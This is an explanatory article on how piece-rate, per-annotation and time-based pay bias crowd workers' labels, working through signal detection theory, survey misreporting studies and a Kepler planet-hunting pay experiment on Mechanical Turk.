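# How piece-rate pay biases crowd workers' labels, and whether brief training corrects it

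## What are crowd workers paid for, and how is bias in their labels measured?

Crowd work is paid work that an organisation divides into small tasks and offers online to a large, changing pool of people. Much of it is labelling, such as drawing boxes around the cars in a street photograph, transcribing a receipt, or picking the better of two chatbot answers. Scientists use the labels as data, and AI developers use them to train and test models. Most of these workers earn a piece rate, which is pay per unit of output, but the unit varies. Some jobs pay for each finished image, which rewards working quickly, while others pay for each thing the worker marks in the image, which rewards marking more. Either incentive might change what workers report. To find out whether it does, researchers need to know exactly what earned the worker money, and they need to count errors in a way that separates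 a tendency to err in one direction from a lack of skill.

### How a microtask platform works

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), launched in 2005, was the best-known marketplace for such work for two decades, and many of the experiments on pay and label quality ran there. Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), and gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). MTurk's rules still matter because workers produced the published data under them.

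Customers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small tasks with instructions, a time limit and a fixed reward. Amazon called each one a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which its *FAQs* for workers described as "a question that needs an answer". Workers were paid only after their submitted work was approved. The requester had 30 days to decide, after which the platform approved the work automatically. A requester who rejected the work paid nothing. Amazon warned workers that a requester might reject work for a wrong answer, an incomplete task or a failure to follow the instructions, and it took no part in the decision. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only from people who had clearly made no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone who had misread what the requester wanted. Workers had no sure way of knowing in advance which requesters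 followed that advice.

Rejection also cost workers future income. Each worker had an approval rate, which Amazon's technical documentation page *QualificationRequirement* defines as the percentage of the worker's submitted assignments that requesters approved. The system showed 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, since a single rejection would change the rate sharply over so few assignments. Requesters could stop workers below a chosen rate from accepting a task, or hide the task from them. Amazon gave 95% as an example threshold, but researchers have often set it higher. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), which combines a literature review with a survey of MTurk workers, cites work that used 98% and work that favoured 99%. A worker with two rejections in the first 100 assignments has a rate of 98%, and then needs 100 approvals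 in a row to reach 99%.

In the survey, workers complained of rejections that came without pay or explanation, and they avoided requesters known for rejecting work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) asked MTurk workers why they had stopped partway through a labelling job. A significant proportion said they were unsure of the quality of their work, and some of these workers feared rejection. This complicates every pay experiment run on the platform, because even workers offered a flat sum regardless of accuracy had reason to suspect that careless labels might be rejected. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of the payment rule and the fear of rejection. The same rule might well have a larger effect where nobody rejects work.

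Pay was low enough that speed mattered a great deal. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* cites a 2018 estimate that MTurk workers earned an average of $3.13 an hour, with a median of $1.77.

AI developers now also recruit through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply programmers, lawyers and other professionals at much better rates. Pay is still withheld on at least some projects. One contractor told the reporter of bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client had cut the time it allowed for each task, and that workers who ran over were not paid for that task.

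### What the money is for

Under per-task pay, a worker earns a fixed sum for each finished item, regardless of what they report in it. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a typical case in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. They received $0.16 for an image with one to seven objects and $0.44 for an image with eight to fourteen. The researchers set these sums by allowing about $0.04 per object, but they paid per image, so a worker who boxed only two of seven objects could earn the same $0.16 as one who boxed all seven.

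Per-annotation pay is a fixed sum for each feature the worker marks, right or wrong. Mao and colleagues showed people graphs of a star's brightness over time and asked them to box each dip that might be caused by a planet passing in front of the star. In the main round of the experiment, one group earned $0.0197 a box. Workers in this group earned nothing for correctly leaving an empty graph unmarked, however carefully they had searched it, whereas per-task pay would have given them the full rate for reporting that it was empty.

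The terms for pay in this literature are inconsistent and easy to misread. Mao and colleagues use "piece-rate" for per-task pay when they review earlier experiments, but for both per-task and per-mark pay when they describe their own. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, refers to pay for "each data unit in a task". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, refers to "flat-rate" schemes. A finding about "piece rates" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether workers were paid per image or per mark.

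Time pay is a fixed sum for each minute or hour worked. Another group in the star experiment earned $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour, regardless of how many graphs they finished or how many dips they boxed. Time pay is easy to confuse with per-task pay set to meet an hourly target. For *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of geological faults in images of the subsurface, the researchers wanted MTurk workers to be able to earn $15 an hour, so they timed the job on members of their own team and set a base rate of $0.12 an image. A worker who halves her time on each image doubles her hourly wage, whereas under time pay it would stay the same. Papers often report an hourly figure to show that workers were paid fairly, but readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the pay was by time or by task.

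A quota pays only for a completed bundle. A hypothetical job might pay $3 for every 25 images, so a worker who stops at 24 earns nothing. According to Mao and colleagues, Mason and Watts tried a similar rule in 2009, and requesters still use rules like it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a set of exam questions for testing language models in many languages, pays contributors up to $0.70 for each of the first 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, then $50 for every additional 1,000, or five cents each. As worded, this means a contributor who stops at 2,900 earns nothing for the last 900.

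An accuracy bonus adds money for correct answers. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), workers looked at twenty pairs of images and judged whether the two images in each pair were identical. One group had a base payment of $0.50 and a further $1 for anyone who got 80% of the pairs right, which means sixteen. A requester can only pay such a bonus on items with known answers, called gold questions. (They become "visible gold" when the worker sees the correct answer during the work, as feedback.)

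When gold labels are scarce, requesters reward a proxy for accuracy. *CRACKS* paid workers $1 for each batch on which their consistency score cleared a threshold, and *Avatar V* (2026), a company paper on video generation, describes bonuses that depend on agreement with reviewers' audits. Neither bonus quite rewards accuracy, because a worker can be consistently wrong, and one who copies the reviewers' habits will copy their mistakes too. Bonuses also depend on workers trusting the requester. In the MTurk survey, 73.0% of respondents said a bonus would raise their effort, against 49.3% for higher pay, but *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* adds that for some of them a bonus would do so only if the requester was reputable. These figures are also workers' predictions of their own effort, which are weaker evidence than measurements.

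### Counting the errors

Suppose a worker inspects 100 photographs of walls, of which 20 show a crack, and can mark each photograph once at most. She finds 16 of the 20 cracks. She also marks 12 walls that have none. Three figures describe her work:

- Precision is the share of her marks that are correct. She made 28 marks and 16 were right, so it is 16/28, or 57%.
- Recall is the share of real features that she marked: 16/20, or 80%. Medical papers call this sensitivity.
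- The false-positive rate is the share of featureless images that she marked anyway: 12/80, or 15%.

The percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute, because a worker who never marked anything would score 80%, close to her 84%.

Precision also depends on how common the feature is. If the same worker, with the same habits, labels a batch in which 60 of the 100 walls have cracks, she finds 48 cracks and makes 6 false marks, so her precision rises to 89%. Comparisons of precision between groups of workers are therefore fair only if the groups saw the same images, or images drawn at random from the same pool.

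When workers draw boxes freely, researchers usually can't calculate a false-positive rate, because they can't count the places where a worker could have drawn a box but didn't. They use precision and recall instead, which require a rule for when a box is correct. Mao and colleagues counted a box as correct if its centre lay within a real dip, which gave workers some latitude in how wide they drew it.

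### Skill and leaning

A worker can label photographs badly because she cannot tell a crack from a shadow, or because she is too ready or too reluctant to call something a crack. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately. Each photograph gives the worker an impression of how crack-like it is. Discriminability, written d′, is how well her impressions of cracked walls separate from her impressions of uncracked ones. The response criterion is how much evidence she requires before she marks a crack. Sharper photographs or a better eye raise d′, but the criterion can change without changing d′.

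Two more invented workers, looking at the same 100 walls, show what this does to the figures.

| Worker | Cracks found (of 20) | False marks (on 80 sound walls) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 16 | 12 | 57% | 80% | 15% |
| Eager | 19 | 32 | 37% | 95% | 40% |
| Cautious | 12 | 4 | 75% | 60% | 5% |

All three have a d′ of about 1.9 by the standard calculation, which assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. The eager worker misses one crack and reports 32 that aren't there, while the cautious worker misses eight and reports four that aren't there. Ranking the workers by precision would put the cautious one first, and ranking them by recall would put the eager one first, although the two see cracks equally well.

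Over-reporting means marking absent features more often than an unbiased worker of equal skill would. In signal detection theory, an unbiased worker misses real cracks at the same rate as she marks sound walls as cracked. At this level of skill both rates would be about 17%, and because sound walls outnumber cracked ones four to one, she would report about 30 cracks where there are 20. So when features are rare, a surplus of marks over real features does not prove over-reporting.

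The share of "yes" responses shows even less when nobody knows the right answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged 3,973 pairings of a fact about a user with a question the user might ask. They labeled about 20% of the facts relevant, while language models doing the same task labeled 40–60% relevant. The percentages alone can't show whether the models applied a looser criterion or were worse at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

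### Noise and bias

Averaging labels from many workers reduces random label noise, because the errors fall in no particular direction, but it doesn't remove systematic label bias, because those errors lean the same way across workers. Suppose eleven workers label an undamaged wall with a dark stain on it. If each has a 30% chance of mistaking the stain for a crack, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong only about 8% of the time. If something makes all the workers readier to mark cracks, so that each has a 70% chance of making that mistake, the majority is wrong about 92% of the time, and adding more workers makes a wrong result even more likely. Pay is an obvious possible cause of such bias, since everyone on a job is usually paid under the same rule.

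The same distinction applies to the labels used to train chatbots. A preference label is a person's judgment of which of two AI outputs is better. Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score AI outputs, then use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The question "which is better?" seldom has a known correct answer, so developers tend to compare annotators' answers with their own. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, and tested whether prospective annotators agreed with the researchers' own judgments. The remaining errors don't necessarily cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators'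 inconsistency was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute this to many people having no settled opinion and forming one on the spot from cues in the task.

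## Why would a payment rule change what a worker reports?

A worker who sees a faint dark line on a wall has to decide whether it looks enough like a crack to mark. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives a rule for this choice from four possible outcomes. If the wall is cracked, marking it is a hit and leaving it unmarked is a miss. If the wall is sound, marking it is a false alarm and leaving it unmarked is a correct rejection. Each outcome has some value to the worker, and she does best by choosing the response with the higher expected value. The rule therefore shows whether a given kind of pay should push her toward marking the wall or leaving it unmarked.

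### The threshold

That means marking the crack when

likelihood ratio > [P(absent) / P(present)] × [(value of correct rejection − value of false alarm) / (value of hit − value of miss)]

- The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in front of her. If cracked walls produce an impression like this one three times as often as sound walls do, the ratio is 3.
- P(absent)/P(present) is the odds that a wall is sound before she looks at it. If 20 walls in 100 have cracks, the odds are 4.
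- The top of the second fraction is what she gains by being right rather than wrong about a sound wall.
- The bottom is what she gains by being right rather than wrong about a cracked one.

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is her response criterion expressed as a likelihood ratio.

The values can include things other than money. A requester who offers a flat sum per image pays the same for all four outcomes, so if the worker cared only about that sum, both differences would be zero and the rule would not set a threshold. In practice she has other reasons to avoid wrong answers, such as a higher risk of rejection or the discomfort of handing in bad work. Suppose she values being right at 4 cents, whether or not the wall is cracked, and that half the walls have cracks. The threshold is then 1 × 4/4 = 1, and she marks whatever looks more like a crack than not.

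Adding per-annotation pay of 2 cents raises the value of both a hit and a false alarm by 2 cents. A correct answer is now worth 6 cents more than a wrong one if the wall is cracked, but only 2 cents more if it is sound. The threshold falls to 2/6, or 1/3, so she should now mark a line even if it is almost three times as typical of sound walls as of cracked ones.

How many extra errors this causes depends on her skill. Landy converts the threshold into a position on a scale of evidence, on which impressions of sound walls average 0 and impressions of cracked walls average d′, both with a standard deviation of 1:

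criterion = d′/2 + ln(threshold)/d′

For a worker with a d′ of 1.5, the criterion drops from 0.75 to about 0.02. Her hit rate rises from about 77% to 93%, and her false-alarm rate rises from about 23% to 49%. If half of 100 walls are cracked, she marks 71 walls as cracked instead of 50, and her precision falls from 77% to 65%, although her d′ has not changed.

Because the formula divides by d′, the same 2 cents raises false alarms more when the feature is hard to see. They rise only from 7% to 13% for a worker with a d′ of 3, but from 35% to 86% for one with a d′ of 0.75, who then marks nearly everything. At 4 cents a mark, the threshold in this example reaches zero, and she does best by marking every wall without looking. Before their star experiment, Mao and colleagues likewise noted that, in theory, workers paid per box would draw as many boxes as they could, most of them wrong.

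Rare features complicate the prediction. If only 20 of the 100 walls have cracks, the threshold without the payment is 4, and a worker with a d′ of 1.5 makes about 12 marks. The 2-cent payment lowers the threshold to 4/3, and she makes about 28. Her false-alarm rate is then 17%, still below the 23% of an unbiased worker with the same skill. So per-annotation pay should always push towards more marks, but whether the result counts as over-reporting depends on how readily the worker marked cracks without it.

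This analysis assumes that the worker knows how common cracks are and weighs the payoffs correctly. Landy reports that payoffs shift people's criteria in experiments, but that people choose criteria badly when the feature is very rare or very common. The formula predicts the direction of a bias better than its size.

### When a mark earns nothing

Under per-task pay, an extra mark brings in no money and takes time. As *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out, a job that asks for every instance of something has two steps, searching the item and then labelling each instance, so an item with more instances takes more work. Suppose a box takes seven or eight seconds to draw. For someone who could otherwise be earning 8 cents a minute, that is about 1 cent of working time. The cent comes off the value of hits and false alarms alike, which is the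 reverse of what the per-annotation payment does. In the example with equal odds, the threshold rises from 1 to 5/3, hits fall from 77% to 66%, and false alarms fall from 23% to 14%. (A worker on per-annotation pay bears the same cost, so the 2 cents in the earlier example should be read as what a mark earns after subtracting it.)

She can also save time by looking less carefully, which lowers d′. If haste cuts it from 1.5 to 1, the same threshold gives about 50% hits and 16% false alarms. The stricter threshold and the haste both reduce recall, but they have opposite effects on precision. The threshold alone would raise precision from 77% to 83%, and the haste brings it back to 76%. Per-task pay should therefore lower recall, but under this model precision could rise or fall.

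*An experimental characterization of workers’ behavior and accuracy in crowdsourced tasks* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Sánchez, 2021) reports an experiment without quality checks in which some workers rushed to save time. The researchers gave MTurk workers diagrams of red and black dots for a fixed payment. In one version, they told 100 workers which colour most earlier answers had favoured and asked whether they agreed. Anyone who disagreed had to count the dots of the other colour. Of the workers who got only two of the four diagrams right, around 60% had finished all four within a minute, against about 10% of those who got three or four right. The experiment didn't compare payment rules, and the quick workers may have differed from the slow ones in other ways, so it can't show that the flat payment caused the haste.

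### Saying "no" to avoid more questions

Survey researchers have studied a similar incentive for much longer. They use the term "motivated misreporting" for giving a wrong answer to shorten the interview. It often involves a filter question, such as whether anyone in the household has recently bought shoes. A "yes" leads to further questions about what the shoes cost, when the household bought them and for whom, while a "no" skips to the next topic.

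Researchers detect the behaviour by changing the order of the questions. In the interleafed format, follow-ups come immediately after each "yes", so respondents soon learn that a "yes" brings more questions. In the grouped format, they answer all the filter questions in a section before any follow-ups. Eckman's *Underreporting of Purchases in the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey* reviews experiments that compared the two. Respondents to a US web survey said "yes" 11.4 percentage points less often in the interleafed format. In a small face-to-face study in Maryland, the gap was 3.3 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. Eckman estimates that households underreport purchases by about 5 points in three sections of the first interview of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which feeds into the official measure of US inflation.

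The interleafed answers could still be the correct ones, because some people tend to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question (acquiescence), and the grouped format might give them more freedom to do so. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* by linking telephone answers to administrative records. The grouped answers were more accurate, which supports motivated underreporting, though the effect did not appear every time. If people learn to dodge follow-ups, they should get better at it with practice, but *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, describes a study of more than 10,000 people interviewed four times in which the quality of answers did not decline. Smartphone users also did not avoid follow-ups more than others, even though long surveys are more tedious for them.

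Labelling under per-task pay has much the same structure as the interleafed format, because reporting a feature creates extra work that the worker can avoid by reporting nothing and moving on. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that labelling is enough like answering a web survey for the same shortcuts to appear. In May 2026, the conference course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) listed motivated misreporting among the known problems of surveys, and whether labels had the same problems was still a question for discussion.

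The most direct evidence from labelling comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but they had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Everyone received the same £1.95 for ten tables. Half only had to say whether each figure was right. The other half also had to type in the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong.

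The people who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms. A stricter criterion produces this pattern, whereas a loss of skill would normally lead to fewer hits or more false alarms, without a fall in both. The effect was weak and did not make the labels less accurate overall. Participants who had to type corrections handled 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Still, the researchers assigned the extra work at random and kept the base pay the same, so the experiment is good evidence that workers report less when reporting takes more effort.

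### Why a worker might mark something anyway

Per-task pay could lead workers to mark too much. A requester who receives an image with no boxes can't tell whether the worker searched carefully and found nothing or skipped the search. A worker who fears that a blank image will look like shirking has a reason to mark something, even though the mark itself earns nothing.

The fear of rejection can be expressed in cents, like the other incentives. Suppose an image pays 16 cents, and the worker thinks a blank is ten percentage points more likely to be rejected than an image with a box on it. Drawing a box then adds 1.6 cents to her expected pay, not counting any damage a rejection would do to her approval rate. The box takes 1 cent of her time, so drawing it leaves her 0.6 cents better off. Her fear lowers the threshold in the equal-odds example from 5/3 to 3.4/4.6, or about 0.74, so a modest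 suspicion of requesters is enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

Fear of rejection affects how workers behave. In *Taking A HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 comments by MTurk workers and found that they protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters, sharing warnings and choosing low-risk tasks. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes workers who might avoid studies with several sessions because a rejection could damage their record. Mao and colleagues report that workers in the star experiment who were unsure of a requester's approval policy did less work at first to "test the water".

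But these are all decisions about which jobs to take and how long to stay. No published experiment appears to have tested whether fear of rejection makes workers mark features on blank items, so this part of the argument is a hypothesis. The same fear could instead lead workers who expect a quick check to mark less, because a requester can spot a box around bare plaster at a glance but has to search the image to find a missed crack.

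If the hypothesis is right, a worker who is afraid to leave an image blank should add false boxes mostly to images where she found nothing, and usually only one per image, because one is enough to stop the image from looking blank. Per-annotation pay rewards the fifth box as much as the first, so it should produce extra boxes on every image that has anything ambiguous in it.

### The predictions, and what they leave out

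The table shows which way each payment rule should shift a worker's labels, compared with those of an equally skilled person who has no stake in the number of marks and no reason to hurry.

| Payment rule | What one more mark brings the worker | Marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-annotation pay | A fixed sum, right or wrong | More | Lower | Higher, unless she hurries |
| Per-task pay, if she thinks blanks are safe | Nothing, and it costs time | Fewer | Unclear | Lower |
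| Per-task pay, if she fears blanks will be rejected | Protection, for the first mark on an image | More on images that look empty | Lower | Unclear |
| Time pay | Nothing, but the time is paid | No push either way | No push, unless she stops paying attention | No push, unless she stops paying attention |

The model includes honesty in the 4 cents, as though workers would trade it for any other gain. But many people won't mark a wall they believe is sound, however much the mark pays. Money can influence these workers only when they are in doubt, which is another reason to expect the largest effects where features are ambiguous.

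In those cases a worker may not know that the pay is biasing her labels. Mao and colleagues suggested that someone paid per box "may subconsciously 'see' more transits" (passages of a planet in front of its star) than someone paid per graph, without being overtly dishonest. Hit and false-alarm rates can't show whether this happens, because a cheat and a sincere worker with the same criterion would have the same rates. The difference matters because a warning about cheating might deter the cheat but would mean little to the sincere worker.

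Workers also care about the quality of their work for reasons other than pay. Some people in the star experiment left because they doubted their own work. Such departures change who produces the labels, which a model of one worker's decisions doesn't cover. How much workers value being right can also change. In an experiment in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), workers marked the centres of cells in images. When the researchers told one group that they would discard its labels, the share of cells it marked accurately was 7.2% lower. That group had lost both a purpose for its work and any reason to expect a check, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered.

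Offering money for accuracy does not necessarily make workers more accurate. Beck and colleagues promised half their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and the offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best on a difficult task.

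## What happened when one labelling task was paid in three ways?

Mao and colleagues compared per-annotation pay, per-task pay and time pay on a single job, using the same instructions and image pool. They knew where the real features were, so they could count both false marks and misses. No other published experiment appears to have done all of this, so the claim that payment rules bias labels depends heavily on their results.

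### Looking for planets

The task came from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers search data from the Kepler space telescope for planets outside the solar system. Kepler measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, the graph of the star's brightness (its light curve) dips for two hours to a day or more. The fraction of light lost is the square of the planet's radius divided by the square of the star's. To a distant observer, Jupiter would dim the sun by about 1%, and the Earth by about 0.01%.

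Light curves are easy to misread because the telescope's measurements contain errors and many stars vary in brightness by themselves. *Planet Hunters* (Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues, 2012) reports that many volunteers mistook a star's pulsations for passing planets. Pulsating stars made up about 17% of the collection but 36% of the stars volunteers picked as likely to have planets. Mao and colleagues removed the most confusing curves from their experiment, but workers paid per mark would still have found many doubtful places to mark.

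To measure accuracy, the researchers used artificial dips that the Planet Hunters team had inserted into real light curves. They chose 250 curves with up to six simulated dips each, and 750 that had none as far as anyone knew. They also gave each curve with dips a difficulty score:

difficulty = standard deviation of the change between neighbouring readings / fraction of light lost in the dip

At a difficulty of 0.2, the dip is five times as deep as the typical noise and fairly easy to see. At 1, it is no deeper than the noise. The curves' difficulties were spread roughly evenly between these two values.

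Each worker began with a short interactive tutorial, which explained what a light curve is, how a planet shows up in one, and how to zoom in and draw boxes. The researchers assigned workers to a payment rule at random, and a banner on the screen showed them the rule and their earnings so far. Workers could take part only once, but they saw randomly chosen curves and could stop after any of them.

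Since none of the payments depended on accuracy, the researchers set limits to prevent the crudest abuse. Workers had to spend at least 5 seconds on each curve and could draw at most eight boxes on it. The session ended after three minutes of inactivity, one hour in total, or 200 curves, whichever came first.

### The pilot

The researchers aimed for the same hourly earnings in every group so that they could tell whether differences in the labels came from the payment rule or from the amount earned. They chose $4.80 an hour, below the $6 that experienced MTurk workers considered fair, because they wanted some people to quit before the time limit and explain why.

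The researchers set the time rate at 8 cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour. They based the other two rates on how quickly volunteers had labelled the same curves and how many dips they had marked. Paid workers who behaved like the volunteers would also have earned $4.80 an hour at 5.57 cents a curve or 4.53 cents a mark.

Paid workers were much faster than volunteers. In the pilot, more than 200 of them labelled about 14,000 curves. Those on per-annotation pay made 1.96 marks a curve, against 1.44 under per-task pay and 1.45 under time pay. Their speed and extra marks raised their earnings to about $11 an hour on average. Per-task workers earned about $8, and time-paid workers the intended $4.80. Some workers made over $30 an hour.

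Workers soon began comparing their earnings on discussion forums and asking why the job paid some of them so well. This was a problem for the experiment because someone who had read about $11 an hour and received $4.80 might have worked carelessly out of disappointment. For the second round, the researchers cut the rates to 3.31 cents a curve and 1.97 cents a mark and left time pay unchanged. They excluded everyone who had taken part in the pilot and asked the new workers not to discuss the job.

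The new rates would equalise earnings only if workers behaved much as they had at the old ones. Mao and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which higher pay led to more work but not better work. This was risky. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out that the early experiments used fairly easy tasks, and that in later ones, money could improve quality where extra effort helps. Searching a noisy graph is a task of that kind. Even so, hourly earnings came out close together.

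### The second round

In the second round, 356 workers labelled over 17,000 curves. The table includes figures for the Planet Hunters volunteers, who had labelled the same curves earlier.

| Payment rule | Workers | Hourly earnings | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-annotation pay (1.97 cents a mark) | 118 | $4.80 | 28 | 1.897 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
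| Per-task pay (3.31 cents a curve) | 121 | $5.58 | 21 | 1.384 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Time pay (8 cents a minute) | 117 | $4.80 | 35 | 1.348 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Volunteers (unpaid) | – | – | 50 | 1.250 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Per-annotation pay produced the most marks and the lowest precision. Per-task pay produced the fastest work and the lowest recall. Time pay gave the best precision of any group and the best recall of the three paid groups. At these speeds, it was also the most expensive, at about 4.6 cents per curve, compared with 3.7 cents under per-annotation pay and 3.3 cents under per-task pay.

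Marks per curve and precision probably describe different sets of curves, so multiplying them would not give the number of correct marks per curve. For the per-annotation group, the product is about 1.2. If those 1.2 marks were 48.5% of the real dips, the curves would average about 2.5 dips each. But only a quarter of the 1,000 curves had any dips, and none had more than six, so the average cannot exceed 1.5. Precision and recall most likely cover only the curves with simulated dips, while marks per curve covers every curve the workers saw.

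If so, the published precision leaves out a large part of the over-reporting. Per-annotation workers found 48.5 of every 100 real dips. With a precision of 63.5%, they must have made about 76 marks. The same calculation gives about 69 marks for per-task workers and 70 for time-paid workers. So the per-annotation group made only about 10% more marks than the others on curves that had dips, but 37–41% more across all curves. Most of its extra marks must have fallen on curves with no simulated dips, where practically every mark is false. This is an inference from averages, and it would need adjusting if the researchers averaged precision and recall worker by worker instead of pooling the marks.

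### Over-reporting and haste

Time-paid workers are the best comparison group for detecting over-reporting because they had no direct stake in how many dips they marked. The researchers assigned workers at random, so the groups should have started with similar skill. The per-annotation group marked 41% more than the time-paid group, and more of its marks were wrong, which is good evidence of over-reporting.

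Despite their extra marks, workers paid per annotation had slightly lower recall of dips than workers paid for their time, whereas the threshold model predicts that a looser criterion will raise recall. The likely reason is that the per-annotation workers also hurried, since working faster let them reach more places to put a mark. They spent 28 seconds on a curve, compared with 35 for the time-paid group.

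Haste also explains the per-task results better than caution does. A worker who avoids marking because it takes time should make fewer marks, miss more dips and be right more often about those she marks. Per-task workers did miss more dips than time-paid workers, but they made slightly more marks and had lower precision, which suggests that they were looking less carefully. They also spent about 40% less time on each curve. Part of that gap was idle time, since time-paid workers were inactive for 15% of their sessions on average, against 10% in the other groups. Excluding idle time, time-paid workers still spent roughly 29 seconds on each curve, while per-task workers spent 19.

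Per-task workers therefore got through about 60% more curves an hour than time-paid workers. Mao and colleagues mention a similar change at the Safelite Glass Corporation, where Lazear found that workers became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to piece rates for installing windshields. Safelite had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, whereas per-task workers in the star experiment earned as much for a badly searched curve as for a careful one.

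The pattern changed with difficulty. Mao and colleagues divided the curves with dips into four groups, from easiest to hardest:

- Time pay had higher precision than per-annotation pay in all four groups, and the difference was highly significant in all but the hardest.
- Per-task workers' precision fell the most as the dips became harder to see.
- On easy curves, time-paid workers had by far the best recall. On hard ones, volunteers and per-annotation workers did best, and per-task workers did worst by a wide margin.

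The recall results suggest that a looser criterion is useful mainly for faint dips. Almost everyone who looks properly will mark an obvious dip, so marking more readily adds little except mistakes. When a dip is faint, someone who marks doubtful cases will catch some that a more cautious person leaves out. An astronomer who can check every candidate afterwards might reasonably accept more false marks to miss fewer planets.

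The differences between the groups are less certain than these significance tests suggest, because the tests compared error rates curve by curve and did not account for one person having labelled many of the curves. A few careless or very eager workers could have affected results across much of the collection.

Paying per annotation increased marking in both the pilot and the second round, which had different workers. Workers paid this way made 35–37% more marks than the other two groups in the pilot and 37–41% more in the second round. The effect did not shrink when the rate per mark fell by more than half, although the threshold model predicts a smaller bias for a smaller payment. Perhaps what workers were paid for mattered more to them than how much they were paid, but the two rounds also differed in other ways, including the forum discussions.

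The effect on speed was less consistent. Workers paid by time earned 8 cents a minute in both rounds, but they took 27 seconds a curve in the pilot and 35 in the second round. In the pilot they were slightly faster than the per-annotation group. Per-task workers were the fastest in both rounds, but they were much faster than the time-paid group only in the second. Mao and colleagues report precision and recall only for the second round.

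None of the groups came close to exploiting its payment rule fully. A worker paid per annotation could have earned about $113 an hour in the second round by drawing eight boxes every five seconds, but the average was $4.80. A worker paid per task could have earned about $24 an hour by clicking through the curves, but the average was $5.58. The bias appeared even though most workers evidently made some effort to do the job properly.

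### Are volunteers a neutral baseline?

Per-annotation workers made 52% more marks than volunteers, who earned nothing from marking or from hurrying. But volunteers are not clearly a better baseline than time-paid workers, because people were not randomly assigned to volunteer or be paid. The volunteers had chosen the work because it interested them, and some were keen amateur astronomers.

The volunteers had also used a different website and tutorial. Registered volunteers answered questions about each star's variability as well as marking dips, which accounts for some of their 50 seconds a curve. In the original version of the site, they clicked a button to create a box, then moved and resized it. According to Schwamb and colleagues, volunteers completed 71% of the first batch of Kepler curves in that version, and the experiment's curves came from that batch. They labelled the simulated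 curves later, in a redesigned version that let them draw boxes directly. Mao and colleagues note that volunteers had behaved consistently across the two methods by a measure similar to theirs, but less strict. The extra effort of making a box might still have led volunteers to make fewer marks.

Volunteers also received feedback, a form of visible gold. After they submitted labels for a simulated curve, the site showed them that it was simulated and where the dips were. Mao and colleagues describe no such feedback for paid workers. But few volunteers can have learned much from the feedback, because half of those who saw any simulated curves saw no more than two.

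The volunteers' labels also seem biased. They had the best recall, but their precision was well below that of time-paid workers. On the easiest dips, their precision was significantly worse than under time pay and per-task pay, and on the hardest, it was significantly better than under per-task and per-annotation pay. Enthusiasm might make volunteers readier to report a planet, and practice and interest might help them with the faint ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

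### Why workers stopped

Workers had to complete a short survey before submitting their work, and the researchers sorted the reasons they gave for stopping. The most common was worry about quality or rejection, which accounted for 67 of the 317 reasons in their chart. Another 63 workers had reached the limit of one hour or 200 curves. Other commitments, such as returning to work after lunch, ended 48 sessions, and interruptions such as phone calls ended 40. Only six people had reached their own target for time or earnings.

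Some of the people who worried about quality feared that their work would be rejected, while others did not want to give the researchers bad data. One worker who stopped for this reason was unsure of having understood the task, and would otherwise have continued. The published categories combine the two motives, so they can't show which was more common.

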